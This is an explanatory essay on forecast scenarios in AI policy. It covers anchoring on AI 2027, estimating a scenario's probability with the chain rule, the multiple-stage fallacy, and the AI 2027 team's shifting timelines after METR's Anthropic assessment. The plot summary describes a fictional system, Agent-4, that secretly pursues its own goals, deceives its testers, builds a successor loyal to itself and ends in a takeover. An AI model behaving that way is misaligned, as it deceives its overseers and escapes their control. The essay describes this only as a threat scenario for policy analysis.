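# Anchoring on a single forecast scenario, and testing policies across many

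## What a forecast scenario is, and why its authors warn against relying on it

A forecast scenario is a detailed story about the future that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy use such stories to think through what companies may build, how governments may respond, and which laws or treaties would help. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about the arrival of AI systems that outdo humans at everything, published in April 2025 by a research group called the AI Futures Project. By October, the group had also published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which recommends that anyone with a policy proposal write a scenario around it. It warns that perhaps the biggest risk of doing so is that the writer may anchor on that scenario, making it the starting point for all later thinking. This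 is a risk because even a best guess can be improbable, and a policy that works in that scenario may not work in any other.

### Terms

A forecast estimates how likely an event or a range of values is, such as a 30 percent chance that an AI system will do all the coding at some large company by the end of 2028. A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go. For example, the coding system arrives, the company keeps it for its own research, a foreign intelligence service steals it, and the two governments start to negotiate. A scenario may or may not come with a probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials who want to test their policies, contains five scenarios that range from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off, and does not estimate how likely any of them is.

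Initial conditions are the facts that hold when a scenario starts, including facts that nobody yet knows. One of them is how hard alignment is, alignment being the job of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A branch point comes later. It is an event or decision after which the future can go in distinctly different ways, such as a government's choice to halt or continue a training run once testers catch the system deceiving them. The difference matters because a policy can push a branch one way or the other, while it can only cope with an initial condition. (Which is which depends partly on who is planning. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that has written on AI scenarios, points out that a fixed fact for one actor may be a lever for another.)

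A scenario tree contains all combinations of the chosen initial conditions and branches, and each complete path through it is one scenario. Three levels of alignment difficulty and one choice to halt or continue give six paths. If a forecaster puts 25 percent on one path and 15 percent on each of the others, the first path is the most likely scenario but still has a 75 percent chance of not happening.

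Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are or what the outcomes are worth. AI is a good example. Convergence Analysis describes a long forecasting tournament in which domain experts and "superforecasters" debated for months, with incentives to persuade each other, and their estimates of AI risk still did not converge. The Government Office for Science uses a stronger notion, in which even the range of possibilities is unknown and calculating probabilities cannot resolve the matter. AI policy hardly needs the stronger notion, because people can and often do put numbers on AI futures, but they do not agree on any single set of numbers.

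A robust policy is one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, by a stated measure. A rule that makes AI companies report serious accidents would be robust over the small tree above if it did acceptably well on all six paths. Robustness therefore depends on what counts as acceptable, so two planners can use the same tree, agree on every result in it, and still disagree about which policy is robust.

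### How AI 2027 came about

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led a team of five in writing the scenario. He had written a similar one in 2021, which got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. For the new scenario, the team started at the present day and kept asking what would happen next, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on to an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

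Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, and the team is less confident in its forecast. In one year, 2027, the fictional systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The team called that pace roughly its median guess and thought one up to about five times slower or faster was plausible. That range is wide enough to matter to a policymaker, because a law that needs two years to take effect would come too late in the story as written but in time if the same progress took five years.

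The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By September 2027, its system Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly pursuing its own goals. The safety team finds worrying but inconclusive signs, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and a whistleblower goes to the press. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches depending on their decision.

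In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company, officials give the AI systems more and more authority, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Outside researchers join the project, and the company goes back to a system whose reasoning people can read. It eventually builds a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) that obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold extraordinary power. In the AI Futures Project's short account, they use it in a way that is largely good for the world.

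The two endings cover less ground than a reader might think. The team first wrote the race ending, which it found most plausible. It wanted to show a more hopeful outcome too, so it went back to the branch point and wrote what it thought was the most likely path from there to humans staying in control. The endings therefore start from roughly the same premises. In both, alignment has already gone wrong by autumn 2027, an American company leads, and China is close behind. A policy that does well in both endings has been tested on only one branch point and one set of initial conditions. Neither ending shows how the policy would fare if alignment turned out to be easy, or if AI progress had stalled in 2026.

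Readers have mistaken the scenario for a plan. The team preferred slowing down to racing, but it did not endorse many of the choices in either ending. It kept its advice for a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July 2026. The group presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

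The other misreading concerns the year in the title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In November 2025 the team added a note to the web edition explaining that, at the time of publication, 2027 had been its modal (single likeliest) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that its medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened, so on the team's April 2025 numbers, which it has since revised, AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. A story needs a date, and the mode is a reasonable choice, but a government that schedules its preparations around that year has misread the scenario.

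### The warning

The October 2025 post is mostly an argument for writing scenarios. The AI Futures Project thinks that many AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible future in which they make the world better, because having to say what happens next exposes vague goals and hidden assumptions. The post also describes the drawbacks of scenarios. A narrative follows a single path, and an author can hardly write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AI. Readers cannot tell which parts are firm and which are guesses, or which details matter. Writing in such concrete detail may also make the writer more confident in views that still have gaps.

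Anchoring is the drawback the group worries about most. The group reasons that the future is hard to predict, so even a best guess may not be that likely, and policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. Covering the possibilities adequately requires many scenarios with different initial conditions and branch points, which is partly why the group writes more than one.

A policy based on a long scenario can be sound even if the scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written. *AI 2027* contains hundreds of details, and most of them have no bearing on whether, for example, AI companies should guard their models better against theft. If a policy depends on only two features of the story, the planner needs the probability that both occur, which may be quite high. The warning applies most to policies that depend on many details of the story, such as which company leads, whether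 a rival is two months behind, and whether a committee meets in October.

A footnote to the post adds a second, psychological problem. People tend to rate events as likelier when they can imagine them easily, so someone who has spent months working out one future in detail may overestimate its chances without having learned anything new. This bias can distort an author's judgement even when the scenario is quite probable, and correcting it would not make an improbable best guess any likelier.

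Detailed scenarios also take a long time to write. The AI Futures Project reports that it spent most of its time for a year on its 2040 scenario. At that rate, no small team will cover many branching futures. The group says that more detail is better but even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. That is reasonable, though a single page leaves out some of the step-by-step working that was the reason for writing a scenario. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course with five scenarios, including a plateau in AI capabilities. The web edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, gives each scenario two endings, making ten futures, none of them worked out in as much detail as OpenBrain's.

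### Scrutiny and planning

The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing an individual plan against a concrete future to validate and strengthen it. It distinguishes this from the older practice of scenario planning, which involves exploring possible futures and preparing for different contingencies. Convergence Analysis similarly defines scenario planning as a group of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures, so that decision-makers do not rely on a single predicted one.

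Someone scrutinising a treaty under which the United States and China pause their most advanced AI training would write out how the two sides come to negotiate, what the inspectors look at, and who is tempted to cheat in the second year. They would then revise the treaty to fix any problems the story reveals. In scenario planning, they would compare the treaty with two or three rival policies in each of three worlds, one where China is two months behind, one where it is four years behind, and one where AI progress has stalled and there is little to pause.

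A proposal can pass the first exercise and fail the second. The AI Futures Project accepts this. It compares scrutiny to requiring construction firms to submit a blueprint and cost calculations with their bids, which exposes unrealistic bids but is not enough to win the contract. The sponsor of a policy usually chooses the scenario used to scrutinise it, and will rarely choose one in which the policy is irrelevant.

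### Where the idea comes from

Scenario writing and warnings about its limits both predate AI forecasts. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn started his career at the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s as a physicist and mathematician and later founded the Hudson Institute, according to the institute's profile, *Herman Kahn*. An older Hudson Institute text, *The Use of Scenarios*, contains much of the 2025 warning. It calls plausibility a virtue in a scenario but advises analysts not to limit themselves to the most probable situations, because history tends to produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. At the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland came to define the practice of scenario planning, as the Harvard Business Review (2013) recounts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, observed that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the fairly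 stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors had become more frequent and occasionally dramatic since the early 1970s. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article on his work, he thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right, yet sooner or later miss a major shift just when an organisation most needs to see it coming. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, note that one of Shell's scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. One correct scenario among several is weak evidence of foresight, but Shell's planners were never mainly trying to predict. Later work on deep uncertainty used computers to compare futures, and researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, a method that runs policies through many computed futures to find where they fail.

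### The planner's questions

A planner who is judging a policy against one vivid scenario should first ask how likely that scenario is, both as written and in the parts the policy depends on. The planner should also ask how far its authors have moved away from it since publication, whether it has already skewed the planner's judgement, and whether reading more scenarios would correct that or just add new distortions. If one scenario isn't enough, the planner must then decide which initial conditions and branch points to include in a larger set.

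The next questions are about the policy. What goes wrong when someone tests it by hand against one future at a time, and what more can they learn by using a computer to test it against thousands? Which measure of robustness should decide between a policy that is never terrible and one that is usually excellent? When is it right to plan for a single future anyway? If no policy does well in every future, what should the planner monitor, what reading should trigger a change of plan, and how long will that change take to carry out?

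## Estimating how likely one detailed scenario is

A scenario comes true only if its initial conditions hold and every later step then happens. To find its probability, a forecaster takes the probability of the start, multiplies it by the probability of the first step given that start, then by the probability of the second step given the start and the first step, and so on to the ending. Mathematicians call this the chain rule. For a start S followed by steps A, B, C and D, it reads:

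P(S, A, B, C, D) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(B | S, A) × P(C | S, A, B) × P(D | S, A, B, C)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact no matter how much the steps depend on each other, as long as the forecaster estimates each step's probability assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a company has just built an AI system that can do all its coding. In the scenario, alignment turns out to be hard, the company keeps the system for its own research, an employee warns the press, a foreign intelligence service steals the system, and the two governments start to negotiate. A forecaster who finds this story convincing gives hard alignment a probability of 0.5 and each of the four later steps 0.7. The product is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 12 percent, which leaves an 88 percent chance that events go differently. That 88 percent consists of a 50 percent chance that alignment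 is easy and a 38 percent chance that it is hard but at least one later step doesn't happen.

The story is still the best guess from that starting point. A path that departs from it at one step, for example because no employee talks, has a probability of about 5 percent if the odds of the other steps stay the same. A path that departs from it at all four steps has a probability of 0.4 percent.

This ranking holds only if no step on the rival paths is nearly certain. If the company sold access to the system instead (0.3), and the rest of that future then followed automatically, that path would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, making it more likely than the story. So a writer who always picks the most likely next step can miss the most likely path overall. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* in roughly this way, one period after another, although scrapping the draft and restarting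 gave the team some chance to notice a more likely path.

### More steps, and steps that depend on each other

The probability falls quickly as a story gets longer, unless the added steps are close to certain. With the start fixed at 0.5, the whole path has these probabilities:

| Steps after the start | Each step at 0.7 | Each step at 0.9 | Each step at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 33% | 41% |
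| 8 | 2.9% | 22% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 6% | 18% |

Some steps are close to certain, so adding them to a scenario barely lowers its probability. For example, a foreign service that has stolen a powerful AI system will almost surely try to run it. Specifying how the other government responds lowers the scenario's probability much more, because that response is harder to predict.

A common mistake is to estimate the probability of each step separately and then multiply. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 0.5 chance that alignment is hard and that, if it is, each of the four steps has a 0.7 chance of happening, considered separately. The probability of the whole path could then be anywhere from zero to 35 percent, depending on how the steps are related. If they are independent, it is 12 percent. If they share a single cause and always occur together, it is 35 percent (0.5 × 0.7). If the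 first step has a probability of 0.7 and each of the others rises to 0.9 once the earlier ones have happened, it is about 26 percent. If the steps make each other less likely, it can be as low as zero.

These events could easily share a cause. If everyone involved believes the system will decide which country dominates the next decade, the company is more likely to hoard it, the foreign service to steal it, and the governments to negotiate over it. A forecaster who sees the company hoard the system should therefore consider the other two more likely.

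Dependence between steps can also make a scenario less likely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) argues that serious failures may set off corrective responses. Companies recall products, legislators pass laws, and governments may agree to bans that they would never have considered otherwise. If a scenario includes a frightening accident, the probabilities of the later steps therefore need to be re-estimated to account for the response. Carlsmith also notes that very rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures, so fast progress can raise the probability of several bad steps at once. A forecaster who is unsure about speed should calculate the scenario's probability separately for fast and slow progress, then average the two results, weighted by how likely each speed is.

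### How much of the story has to happen?

A scenario's probability also depends on how exactly it has to come true. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, a talk on energy and climate forecasting, Morgan explains that a scenario has zero probability if it is an exact line through a space of continuous quantities, such as income, emissions and population over time. A range around that line can have a probability above zero. Similarly, *AI 2027* describes a 6–4 committee vote in October 2027 on a system with specific abilities, and that exact event is almost certain not to happen. It is much more likely that some group of executives and officials will have to decide whether to keep using a system they distrust.

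The planner should decide how broadly to define the scenario based on the policy being considered. A law that makes AI companies guard their models against theft, for example, matters in any future where a foreign intelligence service would otherwise steal one. It matters there regardless of whether an employee talks to the press or the governments later negotiate. A theft might be more dangerous if alignment is hard, but the law is worth having either way.

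The planner can now drop those details and recalculate. Say the chance of theft is 0.7 if the company keeps the system to itself and 0.5 if it sells access, regardless of the other details. The company keeps the system and has it stolen in 49 percent of futures (0.7 × 0.7), and sells access and has it stolen in another 15 percent (0.3 × 0.5), for a total of 64 percent. The forecaster's 12 percent for the full story was correct and is based on the same beliefs, but the people drafting the law need the total chance of theft.

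A planner can find the relevant features by changing one detail of the story at a time and asking whether the policy would then do noticeably better or worse. The features that make a difference define the class of futures, and the rest make the story readable. A different policy will usually produce a different class. For example, the negotiations matter a great deal to a plan to verify a treaty, though the employee is still irrelevant.

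Removing detail from a scenario can go too far. *Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, Burkett and colleagues, 2007), a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, examined a set of 40 greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. Some had similar emissions paths but very different combinations of social and economic causes, so they posed different problems for anyone trying to cut emissions. Others reached similar emissions in 2100 by such different routes that the amount of gas in the atmosphere differed widely.

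The equivalent mistake in AI policy would be to define the class as "China gets a system as good as the American one". China could do that by stealing the system, downloading a model that an American company has published, or building its own, and a security law only helps against theft. If a policy works in one part of a class and fails in another, the planner should split the class and estimate how likely each part is.

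Morgan suggests a way to find the parts of a class that a story has left out. The planner picks the quantity that matters and lists every development that could make it high and every development that could make it low, rather than writing a few detailed storylines. Others then criticise and revise the lists. For the security law, the quantity might be how many months pass before a rival country has an equally good system. Theft, smuggled chips or a published model would shorten that time, and tighter export controls would lengthen it. This "bounding analysis" gives no probabilities by itself, but it makes it harder to overlook developments that the story leaves out.

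Some scenario writers prefer not to give probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Morgan quotes, urged the team behind those 40 emissions scenarios to provide them, but the team expressed "no preference" among its scenarios. Schneider complained that policy analysts would then have to work out the implicit probabilities themselves. He was right, because a minister who spends money on one scenario and ignores another has in effect judged how much each one matters, which depends partly on how likely it is. But scenario writers should give probabilities for classes of futures, since the probability of one exact story will be tiny and of little use.

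### The likeliest year and the middle year

Scenarios with dates bring a further complication, because the most likely year can differ from the median and the mean. For example, a forecaster in 2025 might think a certain AI system has a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the remaining 45 percent spread thinly over later years that average 2040. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent. The mean, which is the average of all the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2033.

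Arrival dates often have this lopsided, or right-skewed, shape because the system cannot arrive before the present but could arrive arbitrarily late. The long tail shifts the mean more than the median or the mode. If the forecaster decided that the late arrivals would average 2060 instead, the mean would jump to 2042, but the mode and the median would not change. If there is any chance that the system never arrives, there is no finite mean.

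In this example, a story set in 2027 uses the most likely year, but the system has only a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. The cumulative probability is more useful to a legislator than the mode or the median, because it shows that a law taking effect in January 2029 has a 45 percent chance of being too late.

The story in *AI 2027* followed the modal year, but the team's medians were later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors also disagreed somewhat. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives April 2025 medians for AGI of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, which made the forecast seem to have moved further than it had.

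The same post distinguishes both figures from a third, the date a forecasting model produces when every input is set to its median. It warns that this date sometimes differs significantly from the median date across all the model's runs. A scenario that uses a middling value for every detail therefore does not necessarily describe the median outcome.

Those medians are now out of date. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The chain rule applies to that assumption too. If the forecast were 60 percent and the chance of no slowdown were 70 percent, the chance of both would be 42 percent. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 would be that 42 percent plus the chance that a slowdown happens and the system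 still arrives that year. Even if the date is right, most of the *AI 2027* story could still be wrong.

### The opposite error

Multiplying probabilities can also make a future look far less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out the standard example. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent.

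The objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen. People forget to make each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, or they adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won the early contests is much less of a shock than watching him win them. They overlook other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so each extra step lowers the product, which gives a sceptic who wants a low answer a reason to add more steps.

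Errors in the probabilities of individual steps compound. If each of the four steps in the theft story deserved 0.85 instead of 0.7, the path would have a probability of 26 percent, about twice the original figure. With eight steps, the same error would reduce an estimate that should be nearly 14 percent to less than 3 percent. Knowing about overconfidence can make this worse, because a careful person hesitates to write 0.95 even where it is right. Knowing about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to rate a detailed story as likelier than one of its own parts, can also make it worse, because a reader on guard against it may accept any low product as the sensible answer.

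Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use the method at all, calling it "a doomed methodology". That goes too far. The chain rule is a mathematical identity, so the fault must lie in the numbers or in the list of steps. Arbital itself acknowledges that the Trump case does not show the original 2 percent estimate was badly wrong. If the last two stages deserved a combined 75 percent and the first four deserved 50 percent each, the corrected estimate is still under 5 percent, and events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen.

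Yudkowsky's other main example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's set of estimates of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps going right. For instance, he had treated the cost of running a simulated brain as a small obstacle because a society advanced enough to scan a brain would probably have cheap computers. He saw only one main route to revival, so he had no important alternatives to add. He also said that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before doing the calculation he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

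He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding fully enough, and wrote that people should take such predictions less seriously for that reason. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He still defends the method because working through the steps guards against the planning fallacy (the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do) and because businesses use it successfully. For example, a company can predict what share of its website's visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get past each page and multiplying those estimates.

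The business example is weaker support than it looks, because a company can base its estimates on how many of last month's visitors got past each page. Nobody has a large set of past cases in which a company decided whether to keep using a deceptive AI system. Kaufman is right, though, that two failures do not show how the method performs in general, and he asked readers for more examples.

Distinguishing the probability of a scenario from the probability of its outcome resolves much of the dispute. *AI 2027* happens as written only if every step occurs, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps should give a tiny number. The exact path to the race ending may have a chance of one in millions, but the outcome is more likely than that because humans could lose control of AI systems in many other ways. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises to estimate the risk of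 catastrophe, which he now puts above 10 percent. He treats such a product as a lower bound and warns that it is sensitive to the number of premises.

Adding other routes corrects this, but it also lets a forecaster who wants a high estimate inflate it by listing more routes, just as a sceptic can lower it by listing more steps. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance that at least one happens, and it is easy to assign 10 percent to a route one has barely thought about.

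### Checking an estimate

A planner can guard against both errors in an afternoon:

1. Name the policy, and cross out every detail of the story that could change without changing how well the policy does.
2. Before multiplying anything, write down a direct estimate of the chance that what is left will happen.
3. Put the remaining features in order and estimate each as if the earlier ones had already happened. Beside each number, note what a person would have learned from watching them happen.
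4. Multiply. Then merge neighbouring steps, estimate the merged steps afresh, and multiply again. If the shorter chain gives a much higher answer, the longer one probably contains too many cautious middling numbers.
5. List the other routes to the same features and add their probabilities, counting each future only once. Cut any route that nobody can describe in a couple of sentences.
6. Compare the total with the direct estimate. If they are far apart, look for the step responsible, and if no single step explains the gap, report both figures as a range.
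7. Where timing matters, give the probability that the event comes before the policy can take effect.

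## Checking how far a best guess has moved: the AI 2027 authors' forecasts

A published scenario doesn't include what its authors learn afterward, so anyone still planning around *AI 2027* should check the team's newer forecasts. During 2025 the team moved its forecasts later, and during 2026 it moved them earlier. By November 2026 they pointed to 2027 again, for reasons the team hadn't known when it wrote the scenario.

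The team has forecast several milestones. An automated coder (AC) is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the team means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025 the team also used a "superhuman coder" milestone, which is similar to AC but somewhat stronger.

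### The forecasts in date order

*Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a member of the team, says that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI, shifted from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team left the story in 2027, still the single year he thought most likely, partly because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five would be slower.

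Two versions of the team's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was later, 2030, because he allowed for possible errors or omissions in the model.

Both men then moved their AGI medians later, according to the AI Futures Project's history of the forecasts. In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his from 2028 to the end of 2029, and by January 2026 he had moved it to December 2030. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 after the team corrected errors in its model, and then to January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the period before full automation. Within a year, evidence from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, challenged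 that assumption.

The forecasts changed direction in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's moved by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the AC medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for their colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their spreads differed even more. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that AC would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

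The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, for example. The team admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming there would be none. Some of the apparent movement between the earlier forecasts and August's could therefore come from clarifying this assumption.

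This table gives medians unless it states a probability. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Milestone and forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC, Kokotajlo | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | – | – | – | end of 2028 | likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | – | – | 35–65% before 2028 (team's range) |
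| TED-AI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | – | – | 35–65% before 2028 (team's range) |

### Grading the story against events

The team also checks whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimates how fast they are moving relative to it, and lengthens or shortens the remaining timeline to match. If events move at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, for instance, something the scenario puts 12 months away would take 16 months.

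By August 2026, events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027, depending on which measures the team included and how it combined them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that a pace of 75 percent would bring AC in mid-2027, and 60 percent in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his AC forecast a month earlier to account for this.

The qualitative grades were mixed. The team thought its early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, was very accurate. Most of the events in its mid-2026 chapter, in which China consolidates its AI projects and rushes to acquire computing power, had not happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in a survey of the public. The team also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security it had given its fictional company.

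The team graded its own predictions and chose the measures. It dropped some older predictions from the August comparison and lacked the data to grade the leading Chinese company's computing power. The single figure for pace also averages measures with different results. The measure furthest behind the story was how much AI speeds up software research, partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of that speed-up at the story's start. Three months later, a closely related measure was ahead of the story.

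### METR's report on Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed test results for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

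The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

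METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this share very uncertain. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest model. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

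Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his argument that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reasons are plausible, but a planner still has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

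The public had less information before November. METR also read public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project used METR's findings to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the gain is 0.9, and adding 80 percent of that gain to the original pace gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, give about 1.2 and 2.6.

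A speed-up of 1.7 would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. This is consistent with the August grade, which averaged many measures, but it shows how much a grade depends on the measure chosen.

It was also far outside what the team's model had predicted. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the model-based ones, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had been under 4 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected little acceleration this year, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3.

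The authors expect SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. The METR report was the largest single reason for the change, though Lifland and colleagues tried several forecasting methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, pointed to SAR in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that employees report pointed to mid-2028.

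They also ran their old model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the others because it comes from a small share of runs that were very unlikely under the model, and the model may be wrong about what happens in them. The authors looked for why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly and warned that their work might contain errors.

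### Objections to the forecasts

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings are evidence only about the automation of AI research. He had largely endorsed the findings at first, but changed his mind within weeks. People who expect AGI to take a long time often think that an automated AI researcher would still lack data from fields outside AI, and nothing METR measured bears on that. He is right, and his point weakens the forecast for TED-AI much more than the one for SAR.

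He also thinks the 1.7 figure overstates AI's contribution. METR ruled out training compute, but not the compute staff use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli estimates that experimental compute at twice its trend level would make progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply, that leaves a factor of 1.9 ÷ 1.24, or about 1.5, for AI and everything else. That is less surprising than 1.7, but still a large acceleration.

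His argument about productivity is harder to assess. He had earlier shown that AI could explain most of the acceleration if it made each researcher seven times faster. He now calculates that a company with such researchers would rather fire 98 percent of them than give up its best models, a trade he doubts Anthropic's staff would accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress, though he expects the true figures to be somewhat higher. But the answers come from a different company, and they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

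His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up in public benchmarks, apparently without better internal models than its rivals. Catching up should have been difficult if AI-assisted research decided who leads.

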